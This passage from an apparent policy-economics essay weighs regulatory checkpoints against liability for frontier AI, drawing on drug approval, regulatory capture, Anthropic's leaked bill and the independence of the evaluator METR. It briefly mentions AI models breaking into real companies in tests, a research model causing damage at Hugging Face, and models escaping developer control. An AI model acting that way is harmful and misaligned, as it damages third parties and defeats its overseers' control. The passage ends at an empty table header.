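Henry and colleagues also assume that companies and regulators draw the same conclusions from the same evidence, but Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles assume in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that they don't. In their model, the developer is at least as optimistic as the rest of society about the harm its AI might do to people who don't use it, and nobody else can observe how optimistic it is.

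The model has two periods. In the first, the developer can release its AI to everyone or try it on a limited group. A larger trial is more likely to reveal the danger but exposes more people to it. In the second period, the developer can release the AI widely or withdraw it.

In the model, liability is a tax equal to the harm that occurs. If the developer and society had the same beliefs, this tax would produce the best outcome. It fails when the developer is too optimistic, even if the developer can pay in full. Suppose a release would bring $1 billion of benefits but might cause $100 billion of harm. Society puts the chance of harm at 2%, so it expects $2 billion of harm and wants the developer to wait. If the developer puts the chance at 0.5%, it expects to pay only $500 million, so it releases.

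The government could instead charge developers for expected harm in advance. To get every decision right, it would have to adjust the charge to each developer's beliefs, partly because an optimist expects more from a trial. Optimists would owe more, so developers would pretend to be pessimists.

The best policy in the model is a two-stage checkpoint. If the danger is uncertain enough, the regulator limits the size of a trial, then uses the results to decide whether to allow a wide release. This works even when the developer can't pay for all the harm, and it doesn't rely on the developer's own estimate of the danger. Guerreiro and colleagues compare the trial with Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Mythos model in April 2026.

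Guerreiro and colleagues judge each outcome by society's beliefs, and their regulator shares those beliefs, which slightly favors the regulator. If the true chance of harm in the example were 0.5%, the developer would be right to release and the regulator would make a harmful mistake by stopping the release. They accept that liability does well when developers know much more than regulators and the two don't disagree by much.

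Much therefore depends on whether developers are too optimistic. Someone who worries about AI in general, as Amodei does, can still be overconfident about his own company's safeguards. The break-ins of 2026 showed that OpenAI and Anthropic had both trusted barriers that didn't hold.

The model also assumes that harm rises in proportion to the number of users. The research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face had no customers, so a limit on users wouldn't have contained it. The regulator would have to limit what such a model can reach during the trial.

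### When harm can't be undone

Trials and withdrawals are useful only if withdrawal stops the harm. In 1937, government inspectors could track down the remaining 234 gallons of the poisonous drug Elixir Sulfanilamide, but nobody could do the same with copies of a model's weights.

Suppose a model is worth $10 billion if it is safe, but there is a 5% chance that it is dangerous and will do $100 billion of harm that nobody can stop. Releasing it now is worth $4.5 billion on average (95% of $10 billion, minus 5% of $100 billion), which is better than never releasing it. Now suppose three months of tests would show for certain whether it is dangerous, but the delay would reduce the value of a safe model to $9 billion. Waiting is then worth $8.55 billion on average (95% of $9 billion), because the developer can drop the model if it is dangerous.

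| Choice | Average value |
|---|---|
| Release now, harm can't be stopped | $4.5 billion |
| Wait three months and learn whether it is dangerous | $8.55 billion |
| Release now, officials can stop the harm at $10 billion | $9 billion |
| Wait three months and learn nothing, harm can't be stopped | $3.55 billion |

If officials could shut the model down after $10 billion of damage, releasing it immediately would be better than waiting. Learning before release is therefore more valuable when the harm is irreversible, even if the release looks worthwhile on average.

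Waiting helps only if someone learns something or repairs the model. Guerreiro and colleagues quote Altman's view that the only way to deal with AI's risks is "to ship product and learn". If he is right about a particular danger, keeping the model in a laboratory for three months would only delay its release. But his method is least attractive when the harm is permanent. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, a trial release has no value as an experiment if nobody can reverse it, and the regulator should forbid any release whose expected harm exceeds its expected benefit.

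Liability can work even when harm is permanent, because a developer that expected to pay the full $100 billion would also choose to wait. But permanent harms are often too large for the developer to pay for, or leave nobody able to sue.

Merger regulators have a milder version of the problem. They learn much more about a merger after the companies combine, but separating them again is expensive. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, work out when a regulator should promise not to reconsider its approval. Such a promise would give companies certainty, but it would suit AI models poorly because developers often change them after release and users keep finding new ways to misuse them.

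Blocking a safe model can also do permanent harm, for example if a patient dies waiting for a medicine. But an agency that realises its mistake can allow the release the next day and stop the losses from growing.

### Evidence from drug approval

Economists have argued for half a century about how many good medicines the FDA holds back. In 1973, Sam Peltzman studied the 1962 law that gave the agency more time to review drugs and required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. He used a statistical model of the drug market before 1962 to estimate what would have happened without the law. According to *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), a critique of the agency, the model predicted about 41 new drugs a year. Companies had introduced about 40 a year before the law, and they introduced about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970.

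Peltzman's model can't show that the law caused the whole drop. Thalidomide had frightened doctors and companies as well as Congress, and researchers may already have made the easier discoveries. Drug research productivity also fell in Britain in the 1960s, though less sharply, which suggests the American law was only part of the cause. A count of new drugs gives a useless drug the same weight as a lifesaving one, and officials later found hundreds of older drugs that lacked good evidence that they worked.

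Even if Peltzman was right about the 1962 law, most proposed AI checkpoints don't closely resemble it, because they would test for danger and not for usefulness. The FDA was already reviewing safety under a 1938 law that gave it 60 days to object to a drug, and companies still introduced about 40 new drugs a year. Peltzman's evidence counts more against making developers prove that a model's benefits outweigh its harms, as Marcus proposed in 2023, than against safety tests in general.

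A more recent paper, *Peltzman Revisited*, estimates that the accelerated approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. Speed is unusually valuable in a pandemic, but an AI agency might face a similar choice if a new model could help defend hospitals against an ongoing cyberattack.

The evidence on false approvals comes mainly from studying deadlines. In 1992, Congress let the FDA collect fees from drug companies to pay for faster reviews, and it tied later renewals of the fees to the agency meeting its review deadlines. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) describes how Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn studied the effect. They collected approval times for all new drugs the FDA reviewed from 1950 to 2004 and looked for changes after 1992. They compared the timing with later safety problems, including withdrawals, severe new warnings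 on labels, and companies quietly dropping some forms of a drug.

KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports on 313 drugs that the FDA approved between 1993 and 2004, 97 of them within two months of the deadline. About 14% of those 97 later had severe safety problems, compared with 3% of the other 216. The difference is large, but it comes from only about 14 drugs in one group and seven in the other.

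The FDA disputed the study. Janet Woodcock, the agency's drug chief, said it wouldn't approve a drug that wasn't ready and could always refuse. CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety* reports that Carpenter and colleagues rechecked their statistics and stood by them. It lists the painkiller Vioxx among the late approvals that went wrong.

Another explanation is that difficult drugs take longer to review, so more of them reach the deadline, and they would have caused more problems under any timetable. Comparing drugs from before and after 1992 helps account for this but may not do so fully.

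Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, in *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, compared drugs the FDA approved before and after the 1992 law. They found no significant difference in how often the drugs later received the most severe kind of warning, and concluded that the evidence didn't support critics who said faster reviews had made drugs less safe. Both findings can be true. Deadlines might cause mistakes in rushed cases while the extra money improves the other reviews, leaving the overall rate about the same. The comparison covers warnings but not withdrawals.

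If deadlines do cause mistakes, those in OpenAI's blueprint would probably cause them more often than the FDA's do. The FDA can miss a deadline and keep a drug off the market while it finishes its review, at some risk to its funding, but under the blueprint an unfinished test wouldn't delay a model's release.

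## Which tool established companies can more easily capture

A tight deadline can weaken a checkpoint by accident, but companies may also weaken one on purpose. Hawley's main objection to an AI agency in 2023 was that the industry would end up controlling it. Companies can also try to weaken liability law. The Illinois bill that OpenAI supported would have protected developers from lawsuits.

### What counts as capture

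In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler made the classic argument that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, because a few companies with a lot at stake lobby harder than millions of customers who each lose a little. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided who could fly the main routes between American cities and had not let a new airline into that business since 1938.

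A company liking a rule doesn't prove capture, though Stigler's theory can make it seem to. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). A critic must say what the public interest requires, show that a rule or its enforcement has shifted from that towards what the industry wants, and show that the industry intended the shift and did enough to have plausibly caused it.

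A company's support for a rule does not prove capture. The company may already do what the rule requires, want to burden its rivals, fear something stricter, or think the rule is right. If Anthropic already tests whether its models can help people make bioweapons, a law requiring its rivals to do the same would benefit Anthropic, but it would also help protect the public from those weapons.

Companies can also gain from capture in two different ways. Stigler worried mostly about rules that keep newcomers out. Carpenter describes corrosive capture, in which companies weaken a rule or its enforcement so that it burdens them less. An AI law could help large labs in both ways, by burdening startups while rarely stopping the labs themselves.

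### Openings in a checkpoint

A company can start by lobbying for a low threshold, which brings in smaller rivals, or a high one, which may leave the company itself out. Even a sensible threshold goes out of date as training runs grow. Suppose a startup trains its models with 10²⁴ operations and triples that amount each year. It would cross a fixed threshold of 10²⁵ in just over two years. If the leading labs started at 10²⁷ and grew at the same rate, they would still be using 1,000 times as much as the startup.

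Someone must also write the tests, and the labs know the most about how to write them. A test might require developers to monitor users and cut off anyone who behaves suspiciously, which a lab can do if it keeps its models on its own servers but not if it publishes the weights. Such a test has a good safety rationale, since nobody can recall published weights, but it would also remove some of the large labs' cheapest competitors. Outsiders would find it hard to tell which reason had persuaded the agency.

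The agency would have to hire its experts from the labs or compete with the labs for them. Karpf notes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and expects that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the lab staff beside them will eventually apply to join them. Even if nobody acts improperly, officials who trained with a lab's staff and see them socially may come to share their view of which risks are serious. The law professor James Kwak calls this cultural capture.

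The evidence on people who leave agencies for industry is less one-sided than Karpf suggests. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) studied lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission and found that those who later joined private law firms had generally been tougher enforcers. A tough record shows a future employer that the lawyer is skilled. An AI evaluator might likewise impress a lab by finding its mistakes, though probably not by delaying its most profitable release.

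If a developer chooses and pays its own evaluator, an evaluator that fails too many models will lose business.

Compliance also has fixed costs, which weigh more on small companies. Suppose tests, reports and secure facilities cost every covered developer $20 million a year. That is 0.04% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion and 4% for one that earns $500 million. Large companies can benefit from this difference even if they opposed the law. After the European Union's privacy law took effect in 2018, websites used about 15% fewer outside technology suppliers, according to Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg (2023). Small suppliers lost the most, and the market became about 17% more concentrated.

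### One agency or many courts

An AI agency would deal with the same five or so developers every year, relying on them for information and perhaps needing their cooperation for the next test. A company that spent $20 million winning over the agency might therefore benefit in the agency's next ten decisions. A jury hears only one case, so money spent persuading it does little to persuade another.

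Judges are also harder to lobby than regulators. A company's lawyers can meet officials to discuss a draft rule, but they can't discuss a case with a judge without including the other side. And a company that influences the courts in one state can still lose in another.

But companies can capture courts too, especially where judges have to win elections. In 2002, a West Virginia jury awarded $50 million against the coal company Massey. While Massey prepared its appeal, its chief executive spent about $3 million to help elect a new justice to the state's highest court. The justice then joined a 3–2 majority that threw out the award. In *Caperton v. Massey* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court held that he should not have taken part. The chief executive evidently thought the spending was worthwhile, but it may not have changed the result, since Massey won again when the state court reheard the case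 without that justice.

Large companies can also get round the courts altogether, because a single statute can change the law for every judge and jury at once.

### Openings in liability

In 1975, after a campaign by doctors facing higher insurance premiums, California capped damages for pain and suffering in medical malpractice cases at $250,000. The cap did not rise until 2023, by which time inflation had removed more than four fifths of its value. Congress gave gun manufacturers much broader protection in 2005 with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act. The act blocks most suits against them over crimes committed with their guns, and Congress did not require them to pass a safety test in return.

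Companies can also keep their own customers out of court. Many contracts require customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator and forbid class actions, and few people will pursue a $50 claim alone. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found in 2015 that people and companies brought about 600 arbitration cases a year in several consumer finance markets, while about 32 million people a year were eligible for relief under class-action settlements.

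Chatbot companies have tried this too. At the Senate hearing Hawley chaired in September 2025, an anonymous mother testified that Character.AI had tried to force her into arbitration under terms her son had accepted at 15, and had argued that it owed her at most $100. The company denied asserting such a limit in her case.

Established companies can also turn liability to their advantage through contracts that make business customers reimburse them for damages. They have the bargaining power to insist on these contracts, while a startup that needs its first large customer usually has to accept the customer's terms.

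Marc Galanter's *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) explains how a company that faces the same kind of claim repeatedly can also choose which cases reach a verdict. The company settles the cases it expects to lose and fights those it expects to win, so the published rulings gradually come to favor it. An injured person has only one case and usually cares more about the money than about the precedent. Settlements are also often confidential. Reuters reported in 2019 that judges had kept evidence about public health and safety secret in about half of 115 large product-defect cases.

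For decades, cigarette makers defeated lawsuits by contesting every point until the other side ran out of money. People filed more than 800 claims against them between 1954 and 1994, but plaintiffs won only two verdicts, and appeals courts overturned both. The strategy stopped working when state governments sued, because they could fund longer lawsuits. In 1998, the largest companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. But states then passed laws requiring manufacturers outside the settlement to pay into escrow for each cigarette they sold, which helped protect the established brands from cheaper newcomers.

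Companies can exploit most of these openings more easily when the victims are customers with small claims. If an AI agent shuts down a hospital, patients who have no contract with the AI company haven't agreed to arbitration, and the hospital or the state can afford good lawyers. Legislators can still cap or abolish the patients' claims, so for the largest harms, the main risk is that companies capture the legislature.

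### Glaeser and Shleifer's argument for regulators

Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Hawley. In *The Rise of the Regulatory State* (2003), they argued that the United States began to replace lawsuits with regulation between about 1887 and 1917 because railways and other giant companies had become rich enough to subvert the courts through bribery, political pressure, delay or better lawyers. In their account, regulation was harder to subvert, partly because each penalty was smaller.

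Suppose skipping a precaution raises the chance of a $1 billion disaster by one percentage point. If the company would have to pay for the disaster, skipping the precaution has an expected cost of $10 million. A regulator that catches half of all skipped precautions can match that expected cost with a $20 million fine. Suppose also that defeating either the lawsuit or the fine would cost the company $50 million. It would not spend that much to escape a $20 million fine, but it would to escape a $1 billion judgment. Knowing this in advance, the company expects skipping the precaution to cost only $500,000 under liability (1% of $50 million), so the threat of a lawsuit hardly deters it.

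The argument is persuasive for routine inspections but applies less well to AI checkpoints. If an agency can delay a release worth $500 million, a developer has good reason to spend $50 million on getting approval. A checkpoint also concentrates that spending on a few officials. Glaeser and Shleifer's reasoning therefore supports fines for skipping tests or hiding records more than it supports a single decision on whether to release a model.

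Their history also reflects a time when workers and farmers had little help against railways. Today, lawyers can represent thousands of victims for a share of the damages, and insurers and state attorneys general also sue. Those changes make courts harder to subvert, though a frontier lab is richer than any defendant in 1900.

### Evidence from aircraft, medical devices and hazardous work

The best-known recent failure also comes from aviation, the example Marcus and Amodei both used. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let Boeing employees check and approve parts of the company's designs on its behalf. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to these employees by November 2016. Boeing didn't give the FAA full information about changes to flight software that could push the plane's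 nose down. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

A House committee later published an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Among respondents who did this work for the FAA, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure. In 2021, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the agency.

Manufacturers had lobbied Congress for more delegation and got it. This is better evidence of capture than the deception, since a regulator can be deceived without being captured. But even this was probably weak capture, meaning that the public was still better off with the rules than without them. Accidents on the large American airlines killed one passenger between March 2009 and the end of 2018.

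Liability didn't prevent the crashes either, and Boeing settled most of the families' claims confidentially. In 2021, it accepted liability for the second crash, and the families gave up punitive damages in return. No jury decided what Boeing owed a family until November 2025, more than six years after that crash.

Ariel Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) examines whether the approval process for high-risk medical devices favors established companies. The first device of its kind spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in FDA review than later ones. Stern estimated that a delay of that length added at least 7% to the cost of bringing a device to market. Small companies were less likely to be first, perhaps because they had more trouble affording the delay. This advantage arises without lobbying, so it isn't capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, but it still helps companies with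 plenty of cash.

The delay shrank considerably once the FDA published guidelines on what it wanted to see, and it had little to do with how novel the technology was. This suggests that officials were slow mainly because they had not yet decided how to judge the device. In AI, the large labs are in front, so they would face most of this delay, and the labs behind them would benefit from the rules that the first review produced. A startup with an unusual new method would be worse off than either.

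Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins found that liability causes a different distortion, shifting dangerous work to small companies. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), they compared industries by how much they exposed workers to hazards such as carcinogens, which can cause illness decades later. They estimated that companies' efforts to escape liability increased the number of small American corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. A large company has a lot to lose from a lawsuit, so it has reason to leave dangerous work to a small one that can go bankrupt instead of paying damages.

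Liability did not shut small companies out of hazardous work, as a costly approval process might, but many of them did that work because they couldn't pay damages. A small contractor is unlikely to train a frontier model because of the cost, but it could easily run risky agents or hacking tests for a lab. An outside firm built the tests in which Anthropic's models broke into real companies.

An established AI company would probably find liability easier to capture in cases of everyday harm to its users, because it writes the contract and can keep litigating longer than the victim can. For a catastrophe that hurts strangers, a single agency looks easier to capture, because the company benefits from influencing it before anyone is hurt, and does so over many decisions.

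### Anthropic's leaked bill

Anthropic's draft federal bill drew accusations of both kinds of capture. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October 2026, while the company was showing it to congressional offices. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the danger would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block the model, and no other agency or official could suspend it.

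*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Both would require outside evaluators, but Anthropic's draft let evaluators certify themselves and did not allow the Commerce Department to set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. In June, Amodei had said that governments and industry should set standards for evaluators and make sure they had enough funding.

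The court would decide everything "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. It would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from not blocking it.

The draft would also have overridden state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would make it harder to get a court order than it is today. The clause might also have hindered the lawsuits in which Florida and eight other states want judges to restrict OpenAI's development. The draft was less strict than Anthropic's own proposal, and Quartz reported in June that the company wanted state rules to stay in place unless Congress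 passed something at least as strict as that proposal.

Sacks made the other accusation, that the bill would hurt newcomers. According to 24/7 Wall St., he wrote in October that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he criticized the threshold again on 30 November, arguing that well-funded labs could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small developers. The threshold is about 100 times lower than the computing power behind the leading models. Sacks is also a venture capitalist, and his position suits startup investors. Anthropic's position likewise suits Anthropic, but self-interest doesn't make either of them wrong.

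The two complaints conflict a little. If Bullock is right that audits would be cheap and undemanding, they would burden startups less. Sacks's worry applies more to a strict version of the law, like the one Hashim wants.

Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the damage thresholds came from California law and that the draft preserved the states' common law on liability. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and answers him in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the power to halt a model needed safeguards against abuse, but he accepted that the standard for using it mustn't be so high that nobody could. He compared it to officials' power to ask a court to act quickly on urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz objected that in those cases a judge can stop the danger first and hear the employer afterwards, and that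 a mistake about frontier AI may be impossible to undo. His argument is the better one for a model that could escape or spread, but it matters less for a model whose developer can switch it off in minutes.

The draft isn't capture by Carpenter and Moss's test, because it hasn't become law or changed how anyone enforces a law. It was an attempt to influence a law, and the motive is open to dispute. Four months before the leak, the government had given Anthropic 90 minutes to take down two models, so the company had good reason to want a judge to check an angry official's orders. Hashim reads the bill as self-protection of this kind. But a clause that protects a company from arbitrary orders works just as well against justified ones.

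Amodei conceded part of the criticism in a 7 December post on X, which 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026) translates. He admitted that the provisions overriding state law had been too broad and that the company shouldn't have presented the text as though it were a finished bill. He said that federal law should mainly set a floor that states could exceed, and he denied that Anthropic had given up on strict regulation. Within three days of the leak, the company had promised changes, which suggests that publicity is a fairly good defence against this sort of influence, provided the text becomes public before a committee adopts it.

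### Anthropic's letter on SB 1047

Two years earlier, Anthropic had preferred liability. In July 2024, it wrote to California legislators about SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models. The bill would have created a state office for frontier models and let the attorney general sue a developer over poor precautions before they caused any harm. Anthropic asked the legislators to drop the office and most enforcement before harm. It wanted the law to deter developers by holding them responsible if a catastrophe happened, and the quality of a developer's safety plan would help decide whether it was liable. It warned that state agencies might be wrong about which precautions worked.

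Legislators made several of the changes. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

Both the letter and the leaked draft limited what officials could do on their own judgment before anyone was hurt. This consistency suggests that Anthropic's position in 2026 was not simply a reversal prompted by its models becoming much more dangerous. In his December post, Amodei says the company was pragmatic and sought the strictest rules that could pass, which annoyed both opponents of regulation and some safety advocates. The episode also shows that a lab can rewrite a liability rule about as easily as a testing rule while both are still before a legislature.

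### METR's independence

The dispute over evaluators began with METR, the nonprofit that Amodei named in September as a possible embedded evaluator. Sacks questioned METR's independence in his reply, according to Constantin, and he would support audits only if the evaluators were independent.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research center that also hosts lab staff. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would disqualify many of these METR employees. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people for the job, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

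The last point is the most serious. An evaluator can keep staff with friends at the company off a case, but if the company can end the arrangement, the evaluator still has a reason to avoid upsetting it. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed in 2001.

Anthropic replied in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's and that METR would publish its findings. It also said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) adds that the team has six people and that Anthropic can't veto the publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic is also paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*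 (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic admitted pooled or government funding would be better.

According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), METR's November report that AI had greatly accelerated Anthropic's progress helped push fears of an imminent catastrophe to a new high. But that finding also supported Amodei's case for legislation, so publishing it wasn't a hard test of METR's independence. Publishing a report that made Anthropic postpone a profitable release would be a harder test.

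The problem extends beyond METR, which belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organizations. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces the donors, board members and former staff that many of these organizations share with one another or with AI companies. The forum has written a standard for independence, but *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds gaps in it. The standard's employment check misses recent jobs at a lab, past consulting and pending job offers, and donors can keep their stakes in AI companies secret. These are openings for influence, but Bak-Coleman goes further than the evidence in calling the evaluations "clearly captured". Showing capture would require finding reports that were more lenient than the facts allowed.

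### Safeguards for each tool

The best evidence on paid evaluators comes from a two-year experiment on factories in Gujarat, India, by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013). Factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other inspectors recheck some readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory was within the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

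Anthropic suggested in June that an agency rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, which would copy part of this, but its October draft left the idea out. Rechecking evaluators' work would be harder than in Gujarat, where a second inspector could measure the same chimney's emissions, because two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model is dangerous. Qualified evaluators are also so few that random assignment would do little about their shared friends and donors. Banning evaluators from working for a lab for a year or two after evaluating it would help, but the government would have to pay them enough to accept the ban.

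A law can protect newcomers by exempting small developers, as California's does for those with revenue below $500 million. The exemption answers most of Sacks's objection about cost, provided legislators keep it when they lower the computing threshold. Stern's results suggest that the agency could also protect newcomers more easily, by publishing what it expects before the first developer applies.

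Disagreement among labs may also protect the public, because an agency is harder to capture when the companies it regulates want different things. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a disagreement over a Massachusetts proposal to make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months. Labs are more likely to agree on limiting their liability to people they have harmed.

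Many of the ways companies can weaken liability are easier to block. Congress has let people who allege sexual harassment or assault refuse arbitration, and it could do the same for people injured by AI. Since 1990, Florida has restricted secret settlements that hide a public hazard. Letting state attorneys general sue for damages on behalf of residents would give victims a lawyer whom a lab can't easily outspend. A later legislature could still cap damages, but companies would have to ask for the cap in public.

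## What happens when approval and liability are combined

A legislature that requires developers to pass a test and still lets victims sue them afterwards has to decide how much passing should count in court. At one extreme, passing bars the victim's claim. A middle option is to let a jury treat it as evidence that the developer took reasonable care. At the other extreme, passing is only a minimum requirement, so a developer that passed can still lose the lawsuit, and one that skipped the test probably will.

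Regulatory approval is unlikely to give developers much protection from liability unless the legislature specifies that it does. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that American courts usually treat obeying a regulation as necessary but not sufficient for avoiding liability.

### Approved medical devices and approved drugs

In 1996, a Medtronic balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery after his doctor inflated it beyond the pressure limit on its label, and Riegel needed emergency bypass surgery. He and his wife sued under New York law, claiming among other things that the design was defective. The FDA had approved the catheter after its strictest kind of review, and a 1976 federal law bars states from imposing requirements on such devices that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that a verdict against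 an approved design would amount to such a requirement, so the claim failed. Patients can still sue if a manufacturer breaks the FDA's rules, for example by building a device that differs from the approved design.

The Court had refused the same protection to devices that go through a quicker review, which mostly checks that a new device resembles one already on sale. The FDA spent an average of about 1,200 hours on each strict review and about 20 on each quicker one.

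FDA approval didn't protect the drug company Wyeth from liability. In 2000, staff at a Vermont clinic injected Diana Levine, a musician, with Wyeth's nausea drug Phenergan. The drug entered an artery and caused gangrene, and surgeons amputated her forearm. The FDA-approved label warned about this danger but didn't tell doctors to avoid the injection method the clinic used. A jury awarded Levine about $7.4 million, and in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) the Supreme Court upheld the verdict 6–3. Congress had not written a clause overriding state requirements for drugs, as it had for medical devices, and Wyeth could have strengthened the warning without waiting for FDA permission.

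The difference comes from the wording of the two laws and from what each manufacturer was free to change, not from the quality of the review, since the FDA examines new drugs at least as thoroughly as new devices. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the Supreme Court barred similar claims against makers of generic drugs because they must copy the brand-name label and can't strengthen it themselves. An AI law that required developers to get permission for every update could therefore block some lawsuits by accident.

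States can let regulatory approval give companies some protection from liability without making them immune. In Texas, FDA approval of a drug's warnings creates a presumption that they were adequate. A patient can rebut that presumption in a few ways, such as by showing that the company withheld important information from the agency. Michigan went further in 1995 and barred nearly all suits over approved drugs, then repealed the law in 2023.

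### How the effect of approval changes incentives

In a hypothetical case, a model passes its test, and the developer's engineers then find a danger that the testers missed. Fixing it would cost $80 million and prevent $200 million of expected harm. Victims who sued would have a 60% chance of winning, or 30% if the jury treated approval as evidence of care.

| Effect of approval | Expected damages the fix would save | Does the developer fix it? |
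|---|---|---|
| Bars the claim | $0 | No |
| Counts as evidence of care | $60 million | No |
| Is only a minimum | $120 million | Yes |

If the fix cost $50 million, the developer would also make it when approval counts as evidence. When approval bars the claim, the fix saves no damages at any price, so the developer would make it only to protect its reputation or its customers.

Barring lawsuits over an approved model also discourages its developer from reporting dangers it discovers later. The agency may respond to a report by withdrawing an approval worth hundreds of millions of dollars, whereas the developer owes victims nothing if it stays silent. A legislature can remove this protection from companies that mislead the agency, but someone has to prove the deception. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the Supreme Court held that patients couldn't sue a company for deceiving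 the FDA, because policing such fraud is the agency's job.

Victims bear the cost of these mistakes. In the earlier example with 1,000 models, the test passed 10 dangerous ones. If each did $2 billion of harm, a bar on lawsuits over approved models would leave the victims with the whole $20 billion loss.

A checkpoint can speed up releases if passing it bars liability claims. The developer in the release-or-wait example would wait if it expected to pay for all the harm. If a 30-day test missed the danger and a pass barred every claim, it would release on day 31. Barring claims also makes approval more valuable, which gives companies a stronger reason to influence the agency.

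### The case for protection

The strongest argument for protection from liability is that a jury may be worse than an agency at judging a design. In *Riegel*, the Court reasoned that jurors see the patient a device injured but not the patients it helped. An agency can at least try to weigh both. If it has done so carefully, a jury that disagrees after an accident may be wrong, and developers that expect such verdicts will hold back useful models.

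In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) adds that without new legislation, judges and juries with no particular expertise will probably write the first important standards for AI, in whatever order cases reach them. He fears that a single bad ruling could set American developers back far more than a month while they compete with China.

Schwartzstein and Shleifer worried that unpredictable lawsuits discourage innovation. In their model, obeying a safety standard should sometimes protect a company from liability completely and sometimes only reduce the damages it pays. Protection is most useful when courts make many mistakes and an innovation brings large benefits that the company can't charge for. Its usefulness also depends on the standard being informative, which is a serious difficulty for AI while nobody agrees on how to test for loss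 of control.

A law can shield companies from lawsuits and still compensate victims. In the 1980s, lawsuits made insurance for vaccine manufacturers scarce and expensive. Congress responded in 1986 by sending most claims over childhood vaccines to a fund that pays without proof of fault and is financed by a tax on each dose. Ball cites estimates that about 85% of the compensation under this program reaches victims, compared with roughly half in ordinary tort cases. A similar fund for AI would need a list of injuries that models are known to cause, which is much harder to write than a list of vaccine side effects. And if every developer paid the same tax, none could lower its payments by being more careful.

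Protection from liability can also persuade developers to accept oversight that the law doesn't require. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) treats liability as the stick and immunity as a carrot that companies earn through audits and disclosure. The government's voluntary tests offer no clear reward. Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* reports doubts that the June 2026 order will work when developers don't know what they would get in return.

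But a liability shield is worth only as much as the lawsuits it prevents. If developers expect to pay for only a tenth of the harm they cause, they will give up little to get one. A legislature that wants companies to volunteer for strict oversight would do better to strengthen liability first. It could also make the oversight compulsory, and then it wouldn't need to offer a shield.

### Bargains proposed for AI

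| Proposal | What the developer must do | Claims it would remove or weaken | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
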